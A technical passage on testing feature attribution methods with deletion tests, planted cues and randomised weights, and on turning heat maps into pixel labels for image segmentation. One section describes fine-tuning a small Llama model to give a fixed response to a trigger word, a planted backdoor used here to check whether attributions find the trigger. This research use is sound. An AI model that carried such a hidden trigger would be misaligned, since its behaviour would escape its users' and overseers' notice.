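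Deletion tests are not enough to check labels that mark which pixels belong to an object. The hen's head in the previous section could pass both kinds of test if the classifier needs the head and can classify the image from it alone.

Dependence is the right criterion when the highlighted part will be blamed for a prediction, or when developers plan to corrupt it and measure the effect on the model. For example, someone may label a photograph "relies on the background", or add noise to the background and use the drop in accuracy to measure that reliance. If the model would have made the same prediction without the background, the label is false, even if the background alone would have been enough to produce that prediction. In the three-word example, b is the better choice by this criterion, because the score is 0.6 without b and 0.8 without a.

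Retraining is usually a mistake in this setting, because a new network may switch to another cue and make the old one look harmless. But testing the original network without retraining brings back the problem of damaged inputs. A practical control is to apply the same corruption to random regions of the same size and shape, and to count only the additional fall beyond this baseline as evidence of dependence. If two cues, such as the background and a caption, are each enough for the prediction, removing either one alone changes nothing and both seem irrelevant, so the tester also has to remove them together.

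## Testing with planted cues and randomised weights

In deletion tests, researchers infer which features a model used from changes in its output, but the damaged inputs make this inference uncertain. They can avoid this by training a model so that they know in advance which features it uses. They insert an artificial cue, such as a watermark, into the training data, make sure the model needs the cue to do well, and check whether the attribution highlights it.

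### How a planted-cue test works

In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) start with photographs in two classes, for example two species of tern. They keep each photograph's label with probability $r$ and flip it otherwise. A classifier that uses only the original content can then reach an expected accuracy of at most $\max(r, 1-r)$. At $r = 0.5$, the original content carries no information about the labels.

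Next they add a cue that depends on the new label, such as a watermark on every positive photograph and none on the negatives. If the trained classifier clearly beats the ceiling on test photographs, it must be using the watermark. Luck is not a realistic explanation, because random guessing has a less than 1 in $10^{43}$ chance of getting at least 190 of 200 test photographs right.

The last step measures how much of the attribution falls in the region $R$ that the cue can alter:

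$$\text{share} = \frac{\sum_{i \in R} |\phi_i|}{\sum_{i} |\phi_i|}$$

For a nearly perfect classifier trained with $r = 0.5$, the share should be close to 1.

Flipping the labels matters because a model can ignore a cue when other evidence also predicts the label. The earlier *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang and Kim, 2019) included classifiers of background scenes in which a foreground object also matched the label. Yang and Kim expected the object to receive a high score. Zhou and colleagues argue that such a classifier could rely on the background alone, in which case a low score for the object would be correct.

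The region $R$ also has to include places where a cue could have been. If positive photographs have a watermark at the top and negative ones have it at the bottom, a classifier can recognise a negative by its empty top edge. High scores on that edge are faithful, although a viewer would see nothing there.

### Results on images and text

Zhou and colleagues trained 100 image networks on pairs of easily confused bird species, with random labels and one of five cues: a watermark, blur, pixel noise, or a change in brightness or hue. They tested plain gradients, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP on the 70% of networks that exceeded 95% accuracy. None of the methods consistently placed nearly all of its attribution in the region containing the cue. SHAP did best, placing on average 69% of its attribution in regions that covered 40% of the image, where a random map would have placed 40%. The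 methods often did better when a watermark was present than when its absence decided the class.

The share is a demanding measure because it adds up absolute scores over about 50,000 pixels, so faint noise across the image can outweigh a sharp peak on the watermark. A labelling procedure that keeps only the highest-scored pixels would be less affected by this noise. But the results varied with the type of cue, so a developer who doesn't know the cue cannot tell how well the method will work.

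For text, the same researchers took 12,000 beer reviews and assigned the labels at random. They then changed every article to "the" in the positive reviews and to "a" in the negative ones. The classifier reached over 97% accuracy, so it was using the articles. Yet the articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 8.6% of the attention, only slightly more than an even spread would give them. This is possibly because the network processes the review in both directions before it computes attention, so the vector for any word can already contain information about an article elsewhere.

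Rationale models, in which a selector picks words and a classifier receives only those words, did much better on this task. Nearly all selected the articles almost perfectly. In a harder version, the articles in one half of each review matched the label and those in the other half were random decoys. The selectors then picked some decoys and missed some real cues, especially those trained with reinforcement learning.

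Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, planted more complicated cues. They used short film reviews, long film reviews and Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity. They copied some of the texts, inserted invented tokens that determined the label, and added the copies to the original data, which made each dataset 20% larger. There were three kinds of shortcut:

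- A single token determines the label.
- A token determines the label only if a second token is also present.
- Two tokens appear together, and their order determines the label.

For the two-token shortcuts, the researchers also inserted single tokens into the original texts without changing the labels, so that one token alone would not determine the label. They then checked that the models had learned the shortcuts. Models trained on the mixed data scored at least 99.7% on a test set where every label followed the shortcut, while models trained on the original data scored 50%.

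The table shows the share of the one or two shortcut tokens that each method ranked at the top. Each range gives the lowest and highest results across the nine combinations of dataset and shortcut. BERT is a transformer, and the LSTM is an older type of network that reads text word by word.

| Method | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the token's gradient vector | 0.87–1.00 | 0.37–1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29–0.59 | 0.35–1.00 |
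| Integrated Gradients, with a mask or unknown-word token as baseline | 0.47–0.99 | 0.71–1.00 |
| LIME, with 3,000 altered copies | 0.59–1.00 | 0.66–1.00 |

The methods' ranking depends on the network. Gradient length is nearly perfect for BERT, but for the LSTM it usually finds only about half of a two-token shortcut. Minor settings matter as much as the choice of method. For BERT, averaging the components of the gradient vector instead of taking its length lowers precision to between 0.34 and 0.46. With Integrated Gradients on short reviews, replacing a baseline of zeros with mask tokens raises precision for a single-token shortcut from 0.29 to 0.71.

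These figures come from one training run per model, so small differences mean little. Gradient length also has a limitation that this test does not measure. Because it is never negative, it can identify important words but not which class they favour. It could therefore be used to select a rationale, but not to supply rewards that need a sign.

### Hand-built models and a language model

For a more recent benchmark, *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) set the weights of neural networks by hand. They compare their approach to unit tests in software engineering, which check one small function at a time. Each network has a single known behaviour, such as adding up weighted features or letting one feature cancel another, so a poor score cannot be due to a model that learned something unexpected.

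All the methods did well on the weighted sum, but cancellation was harder. In the hand-built network, the cancelling feature switches off the unit that would have responded to the other feature, so the gradient becomes zero and neither feature gets any attribution. Integrated Gradients had an average squared error of 0.175 on this task, compared with 0.055 for a sampling estimate of the Shapley values. On networks trained for the same task, Integrated Gradients had an error of only 0.060, perhaps because training had spread the cancellation over several units. A hand-built model can therefore exaggerate a method's weakness as well as isolate it.

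The benchmark also exposed a fault in the widely used library Captum, which applied a normalisation step of the attribution method DeepLIFT at the wrong point. On a test where a correct method should score zero, Captum's version had an average error of 62.9. Applying the step as the original paper recommends brought the error to zero. A software fault like this can make labels wrong even if the developers chose a suitable method.

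Lee and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama language model with 1 billion parameters to give a fixed response whenever a trigger word appeared in the prompt. They made two versions, one of which responded more reliably to the trigger but was worse at other tasks. The scores measure the share of the attribution that falls on the trigger.

| Method | More reliable trigger | Less reliable trigger |
|---|---|---|
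| Deleting one token at a time | 1.000 | 0.078 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.669 | 0.057 |
| LIME | 0.367 | 0.018 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.135 | 0.013 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.040 | −0.006 |

The methods rank in the same order in both columns, but the perfect score in the first column would badly mislead a developer who used the other model. The test also suits deletion unusually well, because one word alone causes the response and no other word can replace it. Lee and colleagues derived their correct attributions by replacing features with a baseline value, which favours methods that work the same way.

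### Cues that the user does not suspect

In all these tests, the researcher knows where the cue is, but developers who read heat maps to find faults usually don't. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied the developers' situation in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs.

One task was to sort X-rays of hands into five age groups. The researchers pasted a hospital tag with the letters "MGH" onto the images of children before puberty. Other cues were a striped pattern and a blurred background. To confirm that a model relied on a cue, the researchers added it to images that the model had placed in another class. If more than 85% of these images moved to the class associated with the cue, they counted the model as reliant. They counted a model as normal if fewer than 10% moved for every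 cue and class.

They then compared heat maps from four methods (gradients, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation) using structural similarity, which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. If a model relies on the tag, the ideal map highlights only the tag. The table shows some of the results.

| Comparison | Hands, gradient | Hands, guided backpropagation | Dogs, gradient | Dogs, guided backpropagation |
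|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliant model with tag present, against the ideal map | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| Normal model with tag present, against the same map | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Reliant model against normal model, no tag present | 0.37 | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.64 |

When the tag was present, the heat maps of reliant models highlighted it, but those of normal models often did too. For gradients on dogs, the normal model's maps were even closer to the ideal map than the reliant model's. A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that the model depends on it. Some of these false alarms may occur because the tag does affect the model's score, but too slightly to change the prediction. In that case the attribution is faithful, and the mistake is to infer from it that the decision depends on the tag.

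Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the maps would not alert anyone to the problem when the tag was missing from the image. The maps could not point to a tag that was not there. The similarities of 0.37 and 0.42 do mean, by the researchers' own rule of thumb, that the two models produced rather different maps, but a developer would notice the difference only by comparing the reliant model with a normal one.

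All the methods were poor at revealing background blur, even when the researchers knew to look for it. This is partly a limitation of heat maps in general. A map that highlights the background shows where the evidence is, but not whether the model is responding to the blur or to the grass behind the dog.

The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier for use. Among people who had not been warned about possible spurious cues, those who saw SmoothGrad maps gave the reliant model a median of 3, compared with 4 from those who saw only predictions. The maps helped somewhat but did not lead people to reject the model. Among those who had been warned, SmoothGrad users still gave the reliant model a median of 3, and they gave the normal model a 4. Warned participants rejected the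 reliant model, with a median of 2, only when they saw a different kind of explanation, which tests the model for concepts that the user names in advance.

### Randomising the weights

Planted cues test whether an attribution finds the right feature, and randomising the model's weights is an easier way to test whether the attribution depends on what the model learned at all. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and computed a new heat map after each step. This destroys what the network has learned, so the map should change. In a companion test, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised over 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

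Maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed, so these methods passed. Guided backpropagation failed, both alone and combined with Grad-CAM, because its maps stayed almost the same however many layers the researchers randomised. These maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without training. They could still yield usable pixel labels, since objects often have clear edges, but the outlines would come from the photograph rather than from anything the classifier had learned.

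In maps from Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, a bird stayed recognisable after the researchers randomised several layers, and the ranking of pixels by absolute score stayed similar. But when they ranked pixels by signed score, the correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. Both methods multiply gradients by the input or by its difference from a baseline, so the picture stays visible whatever the weights are, and a reviewer who looked only at the shape of such a map could not tell a trained network from a random one.

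Passing the check is at most a necessary condition for faithfulness, as the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) says. In the hair model of the first section, a faulty method that always swaps the two scores would pass, because its output changes whenever the weights change. Grad-CAM passed in 2018 but did not reliably find the cues that Zhou and colleagues planted. Low similarity between maps before and after randomisation shows only that the highlighted regions depend on the weights, but researchers sometimes infer more. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for example, takes it as a sign that the regions are what the model really sees.

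Failing the check is not always conclusive either. Yona and Greenfeld, in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), showed that the outcome depends on the data. If a picture contains a single object, a trained network and a random one may both respond mainly to that object, so similar maps need not mean the attribution method is faulty. They made images with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to recognise the digit and another to recognise the shape. The maps then highlighted the object that determined the label and looked different from those of a random network. Guided backpropagation and plain gradients both passed this version of the check.

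Binder and colleagues raised two further objections to the weight-randomisation check in 2023. Uninformative noise can do well on it, because one noisy map does not resemble another. Randomising from the top down also leaves the lower layers intact for most of the test. Pattern detectors that were strongly active in those layers will probably still contribute strongly to the output, so even an accurate map should keep some of its original appearance. These objections make the check a poor way to rank methods, but it is still useful for detecting maps that don't change at all, as long as the images contain something that a trained network would ignore.

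### An impossibility result

Experiments leave open whether a better-designed method would succeed. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that a large class of methods, which includes SHAP and Integrated Gradients, cannot reliably answer some common questions. The theorem applies to methods with two properties. Completeness, as before, makes the attributions sum to the change in output from the baseline, now averaged over all baseline inputs. Linearity here means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function. For such a model, the two properties together fix every attribution:

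$$\phi_j = f_j(x_j) - \mathbb{E}\bigl[f_j(X_j)\bigr]$$

Here $f_j$ is the function for feature $j$, and the average is over the baseline values $X_j$. The attribution compares the output at the input with the output at the baseline, which may be far from the input. It does not measure the slope of the function near the input.

A model with one feature is enough to show the problem. Take the input $x = 1$ and a baseline of 0, and consider three models made of straight lines:

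| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 0.8 | Output at 1 | Output at 1.2 | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.8 | 1 | 1.2 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 1.2 | 0 |

Models A and B have the same attribution, but a small increase in the feature near the input raises A's output and lowers B's. Models A and C behave identically near the input, but C has an attribution of 0. A positive attribution therefore doesn't mean increasing the feature will increase the output, and a zero attribution doesn't mean the output is insensitive to the feature.

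The theorem generalises this example under two assumptions. The baseline must include values outside the neighbourhood of interest, and the class of possible models must be flexible enough to combine any behaviour of interest near the input with simple straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet the second condition. Suppose that a user has to decide from the attribution alone whether a model behaves in one way or another near the input, for example rising or falling. Let the specificity and sensitivity be the worst-case probabilities of the right answer for models of each kind. Then

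$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \leq 1$$

A coin toss achieves a sum of exactly 1, so no rule for interpreting the attribution can guarantee anything better.

This is a worst-case result, and trained networks may rarely behave like model B, so it doesn't mean that every SHAP score is wrong. Bilodeau and colleagues give two kinds of evidence that the problem also occurs on average. In a simple family of one-feature models with a randomly drawn coefficient, the attribution has the wrong sign in 25% to 50% of cases. They also trained networks on five tabular and three image datasets, and used attributions to judge whether raising a feature would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to that feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but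 every method was near chance on images.

The image results are weaker evidence about heat maps as labels than they seem. Each feature was a single pixel, and the researchers changed it by at most a tenth of its range. Most labelling procedures use whole regions and depend on the effect of removing a region, which is a much larger change.

The theorem therefore mainly concerns attributions used to answer the wrong question. An attribution of 1 for model B correctly describes the difference between the input and the baseline, and it misleads only a user who wants to know about small changes near the input. If the user wants to know what removing the watermark would do, and the baseline is a photograph without the watermark, the user can get the answer from the attribution, at least when the watermark does not interact with other features.

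Despite this result, attributions are still reliable for linear models, and the gradient is reliable for sufficiently small changes. For larger changes, a user can run the model on many altered inputs and observe the outputs. If the output cannot change too steeply, random queries will eventually reveal a real effect. For ten features, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 runs would find over 90% of the cases in which a 5% change in the features moves the output by more than 1%, with no false alarms. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features, so this is practical for a watermark of a few pixels but not for every pixel of a photograph.

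Attributions can also score groups of features. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that ordinary attributions cannot represent some very simple functions with one group of correlated features. It also gives a positive result for group attributions, which is encouraging for systems that label regions or phrases.

### From planted cues to unknown ones

Zhou and colleagues recommend a "dry run" before interpreting the model of interest. Developers train similar models that must use known features, then check whether their attribution method highlights those features. If the method misses an obvious planted cue, developers have little reason to trust it with a subtler natural one.

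Success in a dry run may not carry over to other cues or models. For an LSTM trained on long film reviews, gradient times input found single-token shortcuts with a precision of 1.0, but precision fell to 0.35 when the shortcut needed a second token and to 0.59 when BERT replaced the LSTM. The planted cue should therefore resemble the suspected ones in size, visibility and complexity, and the test should use the same network, settings and software that will produce the labels. Planted cues are also easier to detect than most natural ones, because they predict the label perfectly and the model has little or nothing else to use. A natural cue often shares its influence with core features, so its scores may be lower.

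The dry run should include normal models too, because the false alarms that Adebayo and colleagues found would make many labels wrong. Suppose a method highlights a hospital tag in 80% of the models that rely on it and in 40% of those that don't. A dry run without normal models would measure only the 80%. If one model in ten relies on the tag, then out of 1,000 models the method would correctly flag 80 and wrongly flag 360, so only 18% of the "relies on the tag" labels would be true.

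If no suspicious feature stands out in the heat maps, developers can rule out only the kinds of cue that the method found in the dry run, and only for images in which such a cue would be present. They cannot rule out blur, for example, or a missing watermark. Once they suspect a particular cue, such as the tag, they can test for it without the attribution by adding it to images that lack it and counting how many predictions change. Adebayo and colleagues used this test to establish which of their models relied on the tag.

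## Heat maps used as pixel labels for image segmentation

In weakly supervised segmentation, people note which objects each photograph contains but don't outline them. Developers train a classifier on these image labels, then convert its heat maps into pixel labels for training the segmentation model. A classifier that recognises trains partly by their rails can still be very accurate, but the pixel labels made from its heat maps may mark the rails as "train".

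### From image labels to pixel labels

Ahn and Kwak (2018), in *Learning Pixel-level Semantic Affinity with Image-level Supervision for Weakly Supervised Semantic Segmentation*, describe each step of such a procedure, using 10,582 training photographs from PASCAL VOC 2012, which has 20 object classes. They trained a classifier, then computed a class activation map for each class in a photograph's label and scaled it so that its highest value was 1. They set the maps of all other classes to zero, so a photograph labelled only "bird" cannot receive "cat" pixels.

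The next step is to decide where the object ends. Ahn and Kwak gave the background a map of its own, which is high where every object map is low:

$$M_{\text{bg}} = \bigl(1 - \max_c M_c\bigr)^{\alpha}$$

A pixel is labeled as background if this value exceeds its score for every object, so $\alpha$ sets the threshold. With the default $\alpha$ of 16 and a single class in the photograph, a pixel is labeled as the object if its score is above about 12% of the maximum.

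Because the maps tend to cover only the most distinctive parts of an object, Ahn and Kwak extended them to similar pixels nearby, a form of label propagation within one image. They trained a second network, AffinityNet, to predict whether two neighbouring points belong to the same class. Its training pairs came from the heat maps themselves. Apart from a smoothing step, points above about 28% of the maximum counted as object and points below about 9% as background, and the researchers ignored everything in between. AffinityNet computes a feature vector $f_i$ for each point, and the affinity of two points is

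$$W_{ij} = \exp\bigl(-\lVert f_i - f_j \rVert_1\bigr)$$

which is 1 for identical vectors and close to 0 for very different ones. A random walk then spreads the scores between points with high affinity:

$$T = D^{-1} W^{\circ\beta}, \qquad D_{ii} = \sum_j W_{ij}^{\beta}, \qquad M_c^{*} = T^{\,t} M_c$$

In $W^{\circ\beta}$, every affinity is raised to the power $\beta$, here 8, which makes weak affinities negligible. Dividing by $D$ makes each row of the transition matrix $T$ sum to 1, so each multiplication by $T$ replaces a point's score with a weighted average of its own score and its neighbours' scores. Ahn and Kwak used $t = 256$ steps.

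For three points in a row, on a bird's head, its body and the sky, the affinity might be 0.9 between head and body and 0.2 between body and sky. Raising these values to the eighth power gives 0.43 and 0.0000026.

| | Head | Body | Sky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird score before the walk | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Background score before the walk | 0 | 0.19 | 1 |
| Bird score after 256 steps | 0.55 | 0.55 | below 0.001 |
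| Background score after 256 steps | 0.09 | 0.09 | above 0.999 |

The walk changes the label of the bird's body from background to bird, and almost none of the sky is labeled as bird. Finally, Ahn and Kwak enlarged the maps to the size of the photograph, aligned them with visible edges, and gave each pixel the class with the highest score.

The standard measure of label quality is overlap, or intersection over union, which is the number of pixels that both the label and the true mask assign to a class, divided by the number that at least one of them does. The class activation maps had a mean overlap of 48.0% over all classes. The random walk raised this to 58.1%, and the alignment with edges to 59.7%. A segmentation model trained on these labels reached 61.7% on new photographs, compared with 80.8% for the same network trained on human outlines.

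The walk works well for the bird because the head and the body have a high affinity. But AffinityNet learns affinities from the same heat maps it later corrects. If those maps give the rails high "train" scores, AffinityNet will learn from many of its training pairs that a wheel and a rail belong together, and the walk will spread the "train" score along the track. Zhang and Hsu (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Weakly Supervised Semantic Segmentation via Cross-architecture Consistency Regularization*, likewise warn that post-processing amplifies errors once a map has highlighted background that accompanies the object.

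### Why a faithful map can be a bad label

A faithful map can omit most of an object, like the map in the first section that marked only the hen's head. Spreading the scores may fill in the missing parts, but it cannot correct a map that ranks the background above part of the object.

Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right*, prove that no threshold can separate an object from its background if some of the background scores higher than part of the object. They give the example of ducks. Suppose a patch showing a duck's head means a 95% chance that the photograph has the label "duck", a patch of water 40%, and a patch showing the feet 30%, because the feet are usually out of sight. Any threshold low enough to include the feet also includes the water. The probabilities in this example are exactly right, so neither a more accurate classifier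 nor a more faithful attribution would help.

They suggest changing the data as a remedy. Photographs of water without ducks would lower the 40%, and more photographs of ducks on land would raise the 30%. They also argue that some location labels are unavoidable. Their proof covers scores that depend on one patch at a time, so a method that also uses edges or similarity may still group the feet with the duck, provided it does not also include the water.

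Some methods improve the labels by making the heat map reflect less closely what the classifier used. *Region-CAM* (Cai and Abhayaratne, 2025) groups pixels with similar features in a network's layers and gives every pixel in a group the group's average score. On the PASCAL VOC training photographs, its mean overlap was 60.1%, compared with 46.5% for ordinary class activation maps. But a bird's back can get a high score because it resembles the breast, even if the classifier ignored the back, so the heat map is probably a less faithful explanation.

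### Overlap and agreement between methods

Somani and Prasad, in *Rethinking Explainer Trust* (2025), compared attribution methods as sources of pixel labels. They applied each method to a single ResNet-50 classifier and measured how much the resulting maps overlapped the true masks. The table shows most of their results for general photographs (PASCAL VOC), birds (CUB-200-2011) and underwater scenes (USIS10K). Grad-CAM++ and Score-CAM are variants of Grad-CAM that weight the feature maps differently, and occlusion covers one patch of the image at a time.

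| Method | General photographs | Birds | Underwater scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Score-CAM | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| LIME | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| Occlusion | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.66 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| VarGrad | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.42 |

VarGrad, which did very well in the removal tests of Hooker and colleagues, ranks near the bottom here. Integrated Gradients, which did no better than random removal in those tests, overlaps the objects more than VarGrad does in all three collections. The removal tests also have faults, so this disagreement does not prove which method is more faithful, but it is a reason not to use overlap as a substitute for a faithfulness test.

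The methods also disagreed. The mean overlap between Grad-CAM and LIME maps on PASCAL VOC was often below 0.4. Somani and Prasad suggest treating agreement between methods as a sign of stability. Comparing methods can expose the quirks of a single method but not the faults of the classifier, because every faithful method will highlight rails if the classifier relies on them.

Somani and Prasad separately measured coverage, the share of the object that the map includes, and spill, the share of the map that lies outside the object. They used masks from SAM2, a large general-purpose segmentation model, in place of human outlines. On PASCAL VOC, Grad-CAM maps covered only 50–60% of an object on average, while LIME and SHAP maps often had a spill of 30% or more.

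These figures are hard to reconcile with the table. A map must cover at least 70% of an object to have an overlap of 0.70 with it, so either the thresholds differed or the SAM2 masks differed considerably from the human ones. Grad-CAM's 0.70 is also far above the 46–48% reported for class activation maps on PASCAL VOC by Ahn and Kwak and by Cai and Abhayaratne. Somani and Prasad describe their thresholds only as "suitable", and using the true masks to choose them would have inflated the results. The table is therefore more useful for comparing its methods than for judging how good such labels are in practice.

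### Refinement by a foundation segmentation model

SAM2 can outline an object from a few points marking where it is. Somani and Prasad combined several attribution maps, giving more weight to maps that were concentrated and agreed with the others. They then gave SAM2 the high-scoring points as object and the low-scoring points as background. The refined masks had a mean overlap of 78.4% on PASCAL VOC, close to the 79.4% for a segmentation model trained on human outlines.

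Somani and Prasad attribute this success to SAM2's ability to correct and extend the maps, not to the quality of the maps. The original SAM learned from over a billion masks, so they call their method "FM-assisted weak supervision" (FM means foundation model) and acknowledge that it breaks the strict rule of using only image labels. The maps still mattered, since the combined map led to results at least 5 percentage points better than the best single one. But in their comparison of unrefined maps, the combined map already has an overlap of 0.78, almost the same as after refinement. They don't explain this, so the size of SAM2's contribution is unclear.

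Refinement with SAM2 should help more when a heat map covers only part of an object than when it highlights misleading background. SAM2 has learned to segment whole objects, so it can add a bird's body when the points lie only on the head. But if the points for "train" lie on the rails, it may outline the rails precisely, because it does not check whether the label matches the outlined object.

### Background that accompanies the object

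In *Railroad is not a Train*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2021) measured how often methods give an object's label to background that accompanies the object. For trains and rails, their confusion ratio is the number of rail pixels labelled "train" divided by the number of train pixels labelled "train". SEAM, one of the methods they tested, trains the classifier to produce maps that cover more of the object. EPS is their own method.

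| Method | Water labelled "boat" | Rails labelled "train" | Platform labelled "train" | Overlap for trains, from the rails test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class activation maps | 0.74 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 52.9% |
| SEAM | 1.13 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 48.6% |
| EPS | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 78.1% |

SEAM's labels are better overall, with a mean overlap of 55.4% across all classes compared with 48.0% for class activation maps. But they are worse for trains, and they label more water pixels than boat pixels as boat. A developer who compared only the averages would choose the method that makes this error worse.

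EPS takes its outlines from a separate model that detects conspicuous objects. The default version of this detector was trained on human outlines from another dataset. The detector also makes systematic errors, such as missing small people beside a train. To avoid copying these errors, Lee and colleagues counted a class as foreground only if enough of its heat map overlapped with the detected objects. This raised the mean overlap of the labels from 66.1% to 69.4%.

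Later methods try to rely less on outside help. *Separate and Conquer* (2024) reports a confusion ratio lower than that of an earlier method, ToCo, by 79% for boats but only 21% for trains. Zhang and Hsu study industrial smoke, which nearly always appears with a chimney. Their classifier was very accurate, although its maps often highlighted the surroundings. They noticed that a vision transformer produced sharper maps than a convolutional network but was more easily misled by the background, and they trained the two networks to have similar internal features. This can suppress an error that only one network makes, but it won't remove a dependence on the chimney that both share.

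In brain scans, the accompanying region may be another part of the same disease. The core of a tumour and the swelling around it often occur together and touch, so their heat maps overlap. Kumar, Dhamale and Sundaresan (2026), in *Mutually Exclusive Multiclass Lesion Segmentation in Neuroimaging*, first locate the whole lesion and then make the lesion types compete for each pixel inside it. This prevents a pixel from getting two labels, but the label it gets may still be wrong. On one set of scans, theirs was the only method tested with a boundary error below 40 mm for swelling, but its error was still 29.56 mm, which is a large distance in a brain.

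### Random and systematic label errors

A segmentation model can ignore many wrong labels if they are random. Suppose that a fraction $q$ of rail pixels carries the label "train" and the rest carries "background", and that nothing in the photographs distinguishes the two groups. The model must then give all of them the same probability $p$ of belonging to a train. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, has the average value

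$$L(p) = -q \log p - (1-q)\log(1-p)$$

which is lowest at $p = q$. If a random 20% of the rail pixels are wrong, the best-fitting model gives rails a probability of 0.2 for "train" and 0.8 for "background", so it calls all of them background and makes none of the errors in its labels. If 80% are wrong, it gives rails a probability of 0.8 for "train" and even mislabels the fifth of the pixels whose labels were correct.

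Another loss, mean absolute error, is known for its robustness to wrong labels. Its average value here is

$$L(p) = q(1-p) + (1-q)p = q + (1-2q)\,p$$

which is lowest at $p = 0$ when $q$ is below one half and at $p = 1$ when $q$ is above it. For rails with 20% wrong labels, this removes even the remaining doubt. With 80% wrong labels, it makes the model certain that rails are trains. A robust loss therefore does not protect against an error that affects most pixels of one kind.

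The fraction has to be calculated separately for each group of pixels that the model can tell apart. If the 20% of wrong labels always fall on the rails directly beneath a train, $q$ is 1 for those rails and 0 for the others, and the model can learn this pattern. The confusion ratio can also be low when most of the rail pixels are wrongly labelled. If the rails in a photograph cover 15% as many pixels as the correctly labelled part of the train, a ratio of 0.11 means that 73% of the rail pixels are wrongly labelled.

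*Learning to Segment from Noisy Annotations* (2023) points out that errors in neighbouring pixels also tend to occur together. A million pixels may therefore provide far fewer than a million independent labels. Suppose each photograph has a 20% chance that all its rails are mislabelled. Among hundreds of photographs, the share mislabelled will be close to 20%. With five, there is about a 6% chance that a majority, three or more, are mislabelled.

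Errors in heat maps are likely to be systematic because one classifier produces all the maps. If rails raise its score for "train" in one photograph, they will probably raise it in others. *The effect of scene context on weakly supervised semantic segmentation* (2019) reports that adding training photographs improved precision for some classes, such as bottles, but hardly changed it for boats and trains.

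Vorontsov and Kadoury (2021), in *Label noise in segmentation networks*, compared the two kinds of error by damaging the outlines of brain tumours in training scans. They measured performance with the Dice score, which is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas.

| Damage to the training outlines | Fall in Dice score |
|---|---|
| Mild random warping | none measurable |
| Unrealistically strong random warping | 4–6% |
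| Every outline shifted by 5 pixels | about 10% |
| Every outline shifted by 30 pixels | about 53% for three models, 27% for a fourth |
| Random rectangles removed, half of the tumour on average | none |
| Left half of every tumour removed | 5–8% |

The results broadly support the theory, but the experiment probably understates the harm from random errors. The researchers generated a new warp or rectangle each time a scan came up in training, so the errors could average out even for a single patient. The error in a pseudo-label normally stays the same throughout training. In a separate test, Vorontsov and Kadoury randomly exchanged outlines between scans and kept the exchange fixed throughout training. This did far more harm than discarding the affected scans, perhaps because the model memorised the wrong outlines.

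Removing every left half has a surprisingly small effect. A model that copied these labels exactly would find only the right half of each tumour, and its Dice score would fall by a third. The effect may be small because both halves look alike to the model. The errors are always on the left, but among pixels that look the same, only about half the labels are wrong. A bird's head and body look different, so a model can more easily learn to include one and omit the other.

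Developers can estimate $q$ directly by outlining the rails in a small sample of photographs and counting how many rail pixels have the pseudo-label "train". Lee and colleagues made this kind of count using an existing dataset with human labels for water, rails and platforms. Checking the average overlap would be much less sensitive, because rails make up so little of most photographs.

### Testing segmentation attributions by intervention

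Rail pixels may be mislabelled because the classifier used the rails or because the attribution method highlighted them by mistake, and even a high count of such pixels isn't enough to tell which. A deletion test can help. Sakib, Aranya and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion*, built one for models that segment images. They replace the highest-scored 20% of pixels inside the object's true mask with an average value, then measure the relative fall in the model's average probability for the class inside the mask. In a second run, they replace the highest-scored 20% of pixels outside the mask instead and measure the fall in the same probability.

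The attribution method that did best on the faithfulness test covers one grid cell at a time and records how far the probability falls. This is unsurprising, since the test also covers pixels and records the fall. A gradient-based method was faster, and its maps were more stable under small changes to the image. A combination of the two did better on the faithfulness test than the gradient-based method in all 17 runs, but worse than the grid-cell method.

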